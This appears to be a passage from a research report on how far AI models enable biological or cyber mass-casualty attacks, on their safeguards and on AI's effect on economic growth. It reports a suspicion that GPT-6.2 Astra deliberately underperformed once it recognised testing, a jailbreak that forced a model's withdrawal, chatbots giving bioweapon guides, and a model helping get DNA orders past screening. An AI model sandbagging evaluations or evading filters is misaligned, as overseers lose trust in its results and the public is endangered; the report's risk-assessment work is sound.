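Every model that answered beat the median expert, though one reached only the 54th percentile on the screening task. Models did best where published methods exist and worst on the screening task, which required new ideas. The format probably made the experts look worse than they are, because all three tasks required writing code and biologists normally design DNA with dedicated software. Only 9 to 13 experts attempted each task.

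The models did less well on a longer project. In *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to use specialised biological software to redesign a protein from a virus that infects people. The researchers kept the virus and the intended changes secret. Seven models refused every task. Of the others, the best wrote more complete plans than 11 human experts (about 90 points against 55) and chose better among finished designs. The experts operated the design software at least as well as any model.

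Cai and colleagues split the work after the planning stage into eight steps and ran each model ten times on each step. Only one model got a perfect score at least once on every step. It always succeeded on four of the steps, and its success rates on the others were 60%, 50%, 30% and 30%. Multiplying all eight rates, as Cai and colleagues suggest, gives about a 2.7% chance of completing the project. The real chance is lower, because the model received the correct answers to earlier steps whenever it needed them.

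The two steps at 30% depended most on biological judgement. If a newer model reached 90% on both, its chance of finishing would rise to 24%, even if it was no better at anything else. The models in this test date from 2025, so current ones may already be well above 2.7%. Finishing would still produce only an untested design on a computer.

### Developers' verdicts on their latest models

Developers publish a safety report, called a system card, with each major model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for biological and chemical risk and "Critical", the top level, for cyber risk. OpenAI also says it has begun preparing for a model that reaches Critical in biology and is working through four scenarios in detail.

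Anthropic released two versions of its latest model in November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cyber safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that the model falls short of its threshold for novel weapons, which concerns replacing a world-leading specialist.

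Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's results from an exercise in which people had 16 hours to work on a difficult scientific problem with Mythos 5.2. One version involved bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare-earth elements. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have done the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

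OpenAI found a similar weakness when it invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous new ideas out of a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces their conclusion that the model struggles to combine known concepts into creative or novel threats. The experts deliberately used simple, open-ended requests, as someone without specialist knowledge might, so a specialist who asked better questions could get more out of the model.

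These judgements rest on little evidence. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which concerns the previous version of Mythos, criticises Anthropic for relying on a few experts without an outside check. Mowshowitz accepts the decision on Mythos 5.2 but complains that nobody has said what result would have crossed the threshold. Outside evaluators also disagree. The firm Sequitur Research saw large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks, while SecureBio saw some scores rise and others fall.

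Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra detected that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in this model than in its predecessor, and Anthropic reports the same of its own latest models. Noise and differences between tests could also explain the mixed results. But the possibility of deliberate underperformance weakens low scores as evidence of safety, without making high scores less informative.

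Both companies treat their best models as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so people who can use those models without safeguards probably already have weak ability, at least for known agents. There is much less evidence that the models can replace the few specialists who could invent something worse.

### Biological design models

Scientists also use AI models trained on biological data instead of ordinary text. Some predict the shape of a protein, and others write new genetic sequences. In September 2025, King and colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first complete virus genomes designed by AI, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. They started from a small, well-studied bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria and is harmless to people. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced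 working viruses.

About one in twenty designs worked, which is impressive for an entire genome, but experts still had to build and test hundreds of candidates. They could test each bacteriophage design by adding it to a dish of bacteria. No comparable test shows whether a new virus would spread between people, so a small actor trying to design a pandemic virus would have trouble telling a good design from a bad one. At present, these tools are most useful to people who already have a laboratory and know how to use it.

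General-purpose models are starting to help people use these tools who otherwise couldn't. In another SecureBio test, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards rebuilt published biological AI models using only the scientific papers about them, and achieved between 78% and 107% of the original performance. If a general model can rebuild a specialised one from its paper, scientists can't stop a dangerous tool from spreading just by withholding its files. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 correctly predicted the structures of 28 out of 34 virus protein shells, according to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*.

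Design tools matter more to an attacker who wants to bring down civilisation than to one who wants to kill 100,000 people. Existing natural viruses could kill that many, but bringing down civilisation would probably require something worse than any known disease.

### Cyberattack as a second route

AI's cyber abilities improved quickly during 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that a public release would have given attackers previously unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6, released later in the year, could find flaws and parts of an attack but could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. In September, OpenAI (2026) declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level.

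To count as Critical, a model must be able to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6. Astra also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws during testing. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that a specialised version, GPT-6 Cyber, helped researchers develop working attacks on 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown.

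Anthropic has not put Mythos 5.2 at its own top cyber level, which requires a model to run entire operations by itself, inventing new methods and adapting as defenders respond. The two companies reached different verdicts at least partly because they define their levels differently.

These abilities could clearly cause enormous financial damage, but it is much less clear that they could kill 100,000 people. NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released in 2017, is often called the costliest cyberattack in history. It did about $10 billion of damage, with no confirmed deaths. To kill on a large scale, an attack would have to cut off electricity, water or medical care for a long time. About 8,500 people die in the United States on an ordinary day. A nationwide attack that raised that number by 10% would take almost four months to cause 100,000 extra deaths, and one that raised it by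 half would take more than three weeks.

To cause mass deaths, a cyberattacker would have to keep essential services down for a long time while thousands of engineers tried to restore them. Malicious software can spread by itself, as a biological virus can, but people can disconnect infected computers, wipe them and restore them from backups. A small actor might manage such an attack with help from AI, as nobody has shown that it's impossible. On present evidence, though, cyberattacks add little to the chance of 100,000 deaths, and less to the chance of civilisation collapsing. They may matter more as a way to steal things that help with another weapon, including the files of a closed AI model.

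Defenders have had these tools first. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that by June Anthropic had expanded its Mythos programme from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries. Mozilla has used successive Claude models to find and fix flaws in its Firefox browser. In *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026), a Mozilla engineer says that each round has left fewer and subtler flaws, and that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the previous version's discovery measures.

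Fixing flaws makes software safer against the models that found them, but the next model finds flaws that earlier ones missed. An attacker who obtains such a model a year after the defenders did will find far fewer flaws in software that its makers have kept fixing. Old equipment in hospitals and power stations will be much more exposed because its owners seldom update it.

### How soon everyone else catches up

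Restricting access to a model keeps its abilities out of reach only until somebody releases an open-weight model that is just as good. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI used an index that combines many kinds of tests to estimate that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average.

The delay in biology seems to be longer. Liu and colleagues tested two open-weight models from early 2026 on ABC-Bench. Both scored higher than a closed Anthropic model from May 2025 on two of the three tasks and lower on the third, although some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. This suggests a delay of eight or nine months on some tasks and longer on others.

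In ABLE, all four open-weight models did worse than the best closed ones on most tasks, especially long ones. Two of them often stopped when they had barely started. When Cai and colleagues left those runs out, the two scored above the experts' average at operating the design software. Leaving out failures raises any model's score, but the result still suggests that these two lacked persistence more than skill. Developers are working hard to make models more persistent for commercial reasons.

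A delay of three months to a year is a reasonable working range. On that estimate, a model comparable to Mythos 5.2 will become available for anyone to download sometime between February and November 2027. Developers of open-weight models could lengthen the delay by removing dangerous biology from the training data. Copying a model by training on its answers could shorten the delay, though Anthropic has strengthened its defences against people who do this with Claude without permission.

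The cost of using the best models is falling as well. Anthropic's June models cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview did in April, and the November versions are another fifth cheaper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, about eleven weeks after the older model's release.

Falling AI prices probably help economic growth more than they help attackers. Mythos 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output, or roughly 750,000 words. Someone who used that much every day for a year would pay about $14,600, which many individuals can already afford. A business that wants AI to do the work of thousands of people would pay far more, so lower prices make a bigger difference to what it can do. The period Kokotajlo describes, when a determined group can afford AI but it is too expensive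 to transform the economy, may therefore have already begun, and falling prices will end it.

### Safeguards on hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can filter requests, watch for suspicious behaviour and close accounts. For example, when Fable 5.2's filters detect a high-risk request, an older and less capable model answers it instead. Before Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, testers spent more than 1,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets any request past the filters.

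Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw the model three days after its release because of a jailbreak. The episode is evidence that the filters were inadequate, but it also shows an advantage of hosting, since a developer can withdraw a hosted model from all users at once. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and anyone with a copy can retrain it so that it no longer refuses requests.

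Filters also fail in less dramatic ways. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT gave some of these users step-by-step guides, which OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. It's uncertain whether the guides would have worked, or how much they added to what a search engine would have found.

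Independent testers can catch some failures before release. SecureBio asked models to help get dangerous DNA past screening software. With its external filters turned off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the time, whereas previous models had always refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had always refused, so the problem never reached the public, but the early model itself would rarely have refused someone who used a jailbreak to defeat the filters.

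Developers are under commercial and scientific pressure to relax their filters, because most people who ask about viruses have good reasons. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% in August, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which is possible if the blocks it removed were mostly false alarms.

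Another solution is to give approved users a less restricted model. On 30 October, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 for biology and drug development. It is GPT-6 Astra with different limits on what it will answer and no extra training. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives both models' results on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk. GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. GPT-6 Astra therefore looks less capable because it refuses more questions, although it has the same knowledge.

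Limiting access to approved users keeps out nearly everyone, but it lets in trained biologists, whom Righetti considers the most likely to attempt an attack. If the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, the attacker was someone who would have passed most checks. OpenAI requires Rosalind's customers to limit access to authorised staff and to have a qualified person review results before acting on them. These rules would make misuse riskier for an employee, but probably wouldn't stop a careful one.

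### Controls outside the model

Once anyone can download a capable model, protection has to come from outside the model. Making a virus from its genetic sequence usually requires synthetic DNA, which most laboratories order from commercial suppliers. Many suppliers compare orders with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The November 2026 US rules on ordering synthetic DNA apply to these purchases. A government can tighten such rules even after a dangerous model is in circulation, which is an advantage over safeguards built into the model.

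AI threatens to weaken this control. Without safeguards, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on SecureBio's harder test of getting past screening software. That score doesn't mean it would get 70% of dangerous orders past real suppliers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their own, simpler screening test mainly covers the part of the problem that code can solve and leaves out the rest of the procedure. Suppliers that ask customers to prove where they work and what the order is for don't rely only on recognising the sequence.

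The figures below show how much a check on DNA orders could achieve. They add a hypothetical check to the previous section's example, in which 20 million science graduates each had a one-in-ten chance of success.

| Check on DNA orders | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of a successful attack in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 45% |
| Stops four attempts in five | 2% | 11% |
| The same, but AI gets 70% of the stopped orders through | 7.6% | 37% |

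With a working check, none of these graduates would have strong ability, even with the same AI. A specialist's chance of success would fall from 60% to 12%, still just above the threshold. A good control could therefore prevent widespread access, possibly for many years, while leaving a few people able to cause mass destruction. It would have to cover nearly all suppliers, because an attacker can look for one that doesn't check. It would also have to cover machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA.

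If the check only compared sequences, and AI could usually defeat it, most of the benefit would disappear, as the last row shows. A better model would help less in getting past checks on customers' identities, but those checks do less to stop people who already work in a laboratory.

AI can also help defenders in biology. OpenAI offers governments separate access to Rosalind for biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence, and the drug company Moderna was among the first customers for the Rosalind series. But the benefits arrive more slowly than in cybersecurity. Mozilla can send a fix to millions of browsers within days of finding a flaw, whereas a new vaccine must still be tested in trials and manufactured. For the next few years, checks on materials and customers will probably do more than new medicines to keep the means of biological attack from spreading.

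## Economic statistics and growth models

The US economy has not reached mild acceleration, and the world economy is far from strong acceleration. US output grew by about 2.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while mild acceleration requires average growth of 3.5% over five years, with AI as the main cause. World output is growing at about 3% a year, while strong acceleration requires growth of about 19%.

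### Output and productivity in 2026

US growth picked up sharply last summer. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, first estimated that output grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter. On 25 November it raised the estimate to 4.3%, the fastest pace in three years according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% during the quarter, which would come to 4.3% over a full year at the same pace.

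Productivity, or output per hour worked, also rose quickly. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimate of 3.6%, again as an annual rate. BLS published that estimate before BEA raised its output figure, so BLS will probably raise the estimate too. But productivity rose only 2.1% over the whole year, according to the title of BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so the past year was about average.

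An earlier burst of productivity growth also faded. In March, BLS (2026) raised its productivity figures for 2024 and 2025 because people had worked fewer hours than it first estimated. It put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 5.2%, but productivity grew only 2.1% over the following year.

Output figures for single quarters are just as unreliable. The estimates below come from BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), except for the November revision.

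| Quarter | First estimate of annual growth rate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.4% | 4.3% |

The later estimates average 2.4%. BEA changed its figure by at least half a point every time, and the latest could change again on 23 December. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) traces much of the November increase to new data on software prices. If software was cheaper than statisticians had thought, the same spending bought more of it, so real output was higher. A second measure, which adds up incomes instead of spending, grew by 4.4%. This is some reassurance, though BEA adjusts both measures for inflation with the same prices.

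One quarter is a twentieth of a five-year average, so a quarter of growth at 4.3% instead of 2.4% raises that average by about 0.1 points. Growth would have to stay at 4.3% for three years to lift the average from 2.4% to 3.5%. Even then, the acceleration might not last. US growth averaged more than 4% a year from 1996 to 2000, during the computer and internet boom, and then fell back.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). AI spending is offsetting some of the damage from the war with Iran and high oil prices. The gains are very uneven, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), with the United States and China accounting for more than three quarters of net demand for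 imported chips and other AI equipment. Uneven gains make it harder for world growth to accelerate strongly. If countries that produce half the world's output speed up while the rest keep growing at 3%, the faster half must grow 35% in the first year for world growth to reach 19%.

### Growth from building AI and growth from using it

Most of AI's visible contribution to growth so far comes from investment in data centres and the equipment and software for them. Estimates of its size vary widely. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that technology investment accounted for 92% of US growth in the first half of 2025 (cited in Knightley, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, 2026). Economists at Goldman Sachs concluded that AI investment made "basically zero" difference that year (cited in The Spokesman-Review, *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington*,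 2026).

Imports explain much of the gap. Computer equipment makes up about three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of it comes from Asia. Suppose a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $75 million on imported equipment. Statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $75 million for imports, so US output rises by $25 million. Counting only the investment would make AI's contribution in this example look four times as large as it is.

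Counting only the imports is just as misleading. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) reports an estimate that imported AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth in the third quarter, as companies stocked up before new tariffs took effect in December. But equipment that a company imports and installs also counts as investment, which cancels the subtraction, so the imports did not make the economy smaller.

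Estimates that allow for imports are closer together. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that US Federal Reserve economists found AI-related spending added about 0.73 percentage points to the 2.1% growth then reported for the first quarter of 2026. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, estimates that such spending accounted for about a third of growth over the year to the second quarter. The consultancy Capital Economics estimates a smaller contribution of 0.3 points for 2025 and about the same for 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026).

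These national accounting calculations don't show how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Some of the money, workers and electricity would have gone to other projects. Knightley notes that other business investment fell for six quarters in a row while technology spending boomed, and suspects that the technology spending displaced it. If so, even the estimates that allow for imports overstate AI's contribution to growth.

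They also leave out an opposing effect. Share prices have risen sharply since 2022, and shareholders spend more when they feel richer. Knightley assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth. If that means 1.5 cents a year, the $33 trillion rise in their financial assets would have added about $500 billion to yearly spending over three and a half years, or nearly half a point of growth a year. Attributing the whole rise to AI would probably overstate AI's effect, though. Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites a larger estimate, that growing wealth caused about half of the 2% rise in consumption in 2025. A fall in share prices would reverse this effect, and AI shares were already falling in November.

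The boost from investment may also shrink soon. Capital Economics expects the largest data-centre companies to double their spending to about $800 billion in 2026 and reach $1 trillion in 2027. Only the yearly increase adds to growth, and it would drop from about $400 billion to $200 billion, so the boost would roughly halve. If spending then fell by 10% a year, that would take about 0.1 percentage points off growth.

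There is much less sign of growth from using AI. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), the Federal Reserve note behind the 0.73-point estimate, compares industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed industries, such as finance and information, but the gap has been fairly steady over time. It would probably have widened if AI use were already raising productivity a lot. More firms report using AI, but surveys suggest that most use it lightly. Soto and colleagues conclude that the economy is still in a "buildout phase".

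Total productivity growth has averaged 0.7 percentage points higher since 2019 than in the previous business cycle, and some of that improvement came before modern AI. Unless something else has been slowing productivity growth, AI use probably adds at most a few tenths of a point to it a year.

### Why the figures trail what AI can do

A firm that wants to use AI for more than isolated tasks has to connect it to its own records and software, retrain staff and decide who checks the results, and these costs come before the benefits arrive. New technologies with many uses require large investments of this kind in organisation and know-how, much of which statisticians don't count as investment. Economists call the resulting pattern in the statistics the productivity J-curve, an idea that *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) credits to Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson.

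For example, suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. Five of them then spend two years reorganising the firm around AI, and output drops to 95 units a year. Measured productivity falls by 5%, although the firm is building something valuable. In the third year, all 100 return to their usual work and make 115 units. Measured productivity then rises by 21%, but the firm is only 15% more productive than it was before the reorganisation.

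Faster work on one task may also do little for the firm. If a programmer spends 30% of the day writing code and AI doubles the speed, that saves 15% of the day. Customers get their software no sooner if it still waits weeks for a security review. Checking AI's work can add delays. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of human verification as the main limit on growth, because AI can produce far more work than people can check, including work that only looks useful.

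Some of AI's benefits don't show up in output figures. Knightley cites bank data suggesting that only 2% to 3% of American households pay for AI, typically $20 to $30 a month, so their subscriptions total roughly $1 billion a year in a $31 trillion economy. Someone who gets good medical advice from a free chatbot may benefit a great deal without adding anything to output, and may even reduce it by skipping a visit to the doctor. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) also points to health as a possible gain that discussions of jobs and output neglect.

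These delays affect the world's preparedness for an attack in different ways. Reorganisation delays the extra wealth itself. Unpriced benefits, such as earlier diagnosis of disease, may protect people better before growth rises, but they don't give governments more tax revenue to spend on protection.

### How a few slow tasks hold growth down

Economists often model the economy as a collection of tasks and study what happens when machines take over some of them. In the simplest version, the productivity gain is the share of the economy that AI affects times the average percentage cost saving there. If AI cuts costs by 15% in tasks worth 5% of the economy, productivity rises by 0.75%. Spread over ten years, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

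The economist Daron Acemoglu reached a result of that size in 2024. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of the data behind it and calculated 0.7 points a year instead. Even the higher figure would lift a 2% baseline only to 2.7%. Both estimates are old by the standards of AI, and the method's accuracy depends on its inputs. To raise growth from 2% to 3.5% for five years, AI would have to add about 7.5% to output. By the same method, it could do so if it cut costs by 30% in tasks worth a quarter of the economy. That is a lot of change in five years, but it doesn't require AI that can do every task.

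This method works for small changes, but for large ones, the tasks AI can't do become more important. Suppose producing something takes 100 hours of work, and AI can help with 80 of them. Each year AI halves the time those tasks take, while the other 20 hours never change.

| Year | Hours on tasks AI can help with | Other hours | Growth in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | – |
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
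| 2 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 20 | 11% |

AI improves as quickly in the fifth year as in the first, but growth keeps slowing because so little time is left to save. Output per hour can never rise more than fivefold.

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. In their model, the hardest tasks to automate can limit growth, although growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford develop the approach using data on past automation. They call the slow tasks "weak links". How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, the economy needs some of every task, and total output stays finite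 even if output from most tasks is unlimited.

If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Jones and Tonetti mainly use σ = 0.3.

| Tasks with unlimited productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | ×1.01 | ×1.02 | ×1.06 |
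| Cognitive work (a third) | ×1.19 | ×1.5 | ×3.4 |
| Almost everything (95%) | ×3.6 | ×20 | ×8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti stress how small the gains in the first column are. Unlimited productivity in all cognitive work would raise output by only 19%. But if that rise came over ten years, it would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth, enough to take a 2% baseline past the mild threshold. By the same formula, just doubling productivity in cognitive work would raise output by 14%. Weak links are therefore a poor reason to think that mild acceleration is out of reach.

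They are a better reason to doubt strong acceleration. If the world economy would have grown by 3% a year anyway, doubling it within four years would require AI to multiply output by nearly 1.8. With σ = 0.3, machines would have to become infinitely productive in that time at tasks worth about three quarters of the world economy, and with σ = 0.5, at tasks worth 44% of it. Either way, machines would have to take over physical work in poor countries as well as office work in rich ones.

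The formula understates the gains in one way, because it assumes that people whose work AI takes over do nothing else. Many would move to the remaining tasks and ease the shortage there. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this move in a similar model of AI research. If AI can do 90% of research tasks and computing power is unlimited, research output in that model can rise to at most 27 times its original level with σ = 0.3, and 100 times with σ = 0.5. Without the move to other tasks, the limits are 2.7 and 10 times.

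Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might speed up as it leads to more ideas, which lead to more automation. In their slow case, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, in which machines improved about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their previous trend. In the fast case, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

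In the fast case, income per person is growing by 4.2% a year at the start. The US economy doesn't yet resemble that case, because total output grew by only about 2.4% over the past year, and output per person by less. Labour's share of output has fallen to 53%, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share would be expected to fall if machines were taking over more of the work, but it was falling long before modern AI.

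The historical data behind the simulations are shaky. Jones and Tonetti estimated which tasks businesses had automated each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, and they call this measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, their lower bound for machines' advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The paper is a preliminary draft.

Critics mostly object that the model automates the remaining tasks too slowly. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, against 13% in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, because it expects automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also attributes the two camps' disagreement mainly to their beliefs about weak links. If AI and robots soon do nearly everything,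 a model based on past automation won't predict it. A few quarters of data can't show which side is right, because the fast and slow paths can look much the same until most tasks are automated.

Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, since breaking one link can do great damage. Someone could use an AI that excels at software to hack a financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI had transformed the economy. The argument is stronger for sabotage than for making a biological weapon, because one hard step can stop someone from making the weapon, just as one slow task can hold back an economy.

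### When growth could explode

Several economists and AI researchers think that growth could become far faster than anything in history. Tom Davidson (2021) and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) explain how. Today, a country that doubles its machines but not its workers gets much less than twice the output. If AI and robots could do people's jobs, the country could expand its workforce by building more of them. It could then double everything that goes into production, double its output, and use the extra output to build more machines. Some of those machines would do research, which would make the next ones better.

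Full automation wouldn't necessarily speed up growth much, though. If machines do all the work, the stock of machines grows each year by what people reinvest minus what wears out. Jones and Tonetti assume that people reinvest 20% of output, that capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and that 5% of it wears out each year. Investment then adds 8% to the stock each year and wear removes 5%, so the economy grows by 3%, no faster than today.

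The explosion comes from machines getting better or people reinvesting more. Suppose machines' productivity also improves by 10% a year, as in Jones and Tonetti's fast case. Growth then starts at 13% and keeps rising, because better machines produce more output to reinvest. It passes 19% after about six years. About nine years after full automation, the economy is for the first time twice as large as it was four years earlier. If people reinvested 40% of output, growth would be 21% from the start. They might well do so if returns were that high, but they would then consume a much smaller share of each year's output.

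Recent models disagree about how much automation this process needs. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model from the same year in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* mentions newer work by Davidson on the demanding conditions under which automating AI research would produce explosive growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* identifies two such conditions and argues that progress on either one alone eventually runs out. AI has to become able to do more research tasks, or the tasks left to humans will limit progress. It also has to become cheaper to run, because otherwise the number of AI researchers stops growing.

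A permanent bottleneck wouldn't rule out strong acceleration, which requires only one doubling of world output within four years. In the table above, with σ = 0.3, automating 95% of tasks multiplies output by 3.6. If that gain came steadily over nine years or less, on top of ordinary growth of 3% a year, the world economy would double within four years at least once before growth slowed.

### How long each threshold would take

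Mild acceleration would require AI that makes a large part of office work much cheaper. Such AI may already exist or be a year or two away. Companies would then need perhaps two to seven years to reorganise around it before growth reached 4% or 5%. The five-year average would take another three or four years to catch up, or less if growth had been rising in the meantime. A total delay of four to ten years seems reasonable, with about six as a middle estimate. This estimate rests more on judgement than on measurement, because nobody has seen companies adopt a technology that improves this quickly.

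The IMF's forecasts make it unlikely that the five-year average of US growth will pass 3.5% very early. The IMF expects growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027. If growth then jumped to 5% in 2028 and stayed there, the average would pass 3.5% in 2030. If it jumped to 4% instead, that would happen in 2031. A larger investment boom could bring the date forward even before companies change how they work, but only on the loose reading, which counts spending on data centres as growth caused by AI. A collapse in AI spending could delay it by several years.

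Strong acceleration needs AI and robots that can do nearly all kinds of work, including physical work, at a cost that makes them worth building in huge numbers. After that, the illustrations above suggest a delay of four to nine years before the world economy completes a four-year doubling. Permits, shortages of materials and resistance from people who lose their jobs could add several more years. A total delay of five to fifteen years is plausible. It could be shorter if AI designs better robots and factories before it can do every job, since growth would already be rising when machines took over the last tasks. If people insist on keeping enough essential tasks for themselves, the world economy may never grow that fast.

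## Forecasts by experts and superforecasters

Researchers have asked several hundred biologists, economists, AI specialists and practised forecasters for numerical forecasts about the spread of the means of mass destruction and about AI's effect on economic growth. The Forecasting Research Institute ran most of these surveys, comparing experts with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. Many earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Superforecasters' record is mostly on short-term questions, so nobody knows how well they can forecast decades ahead.

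### Human-caused epidemics

The institute held a large tournament between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* gives the results for biology. The median superforecaster expected 0.038 biological attacks by non-state actors that killed 100,000 people by 2050, or about a 0.14% chance a year, and four times as many by states. The median biorisk expert expected none by either. Yet the same experts gave about a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. Accidents, or attacks after 2050, could explain the difference, but Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular causes. Only 14 biorisk experts took part, and eight of them were graduate students.

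In 2025, for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then gave new estimates for thirteen scenarios in which AI had reached a particular standard by early 2026.

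| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of annual risk |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and compulsory checks on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters started from a similar place, 0.38%, but went up only to 0.7% if AI matched the virologists.

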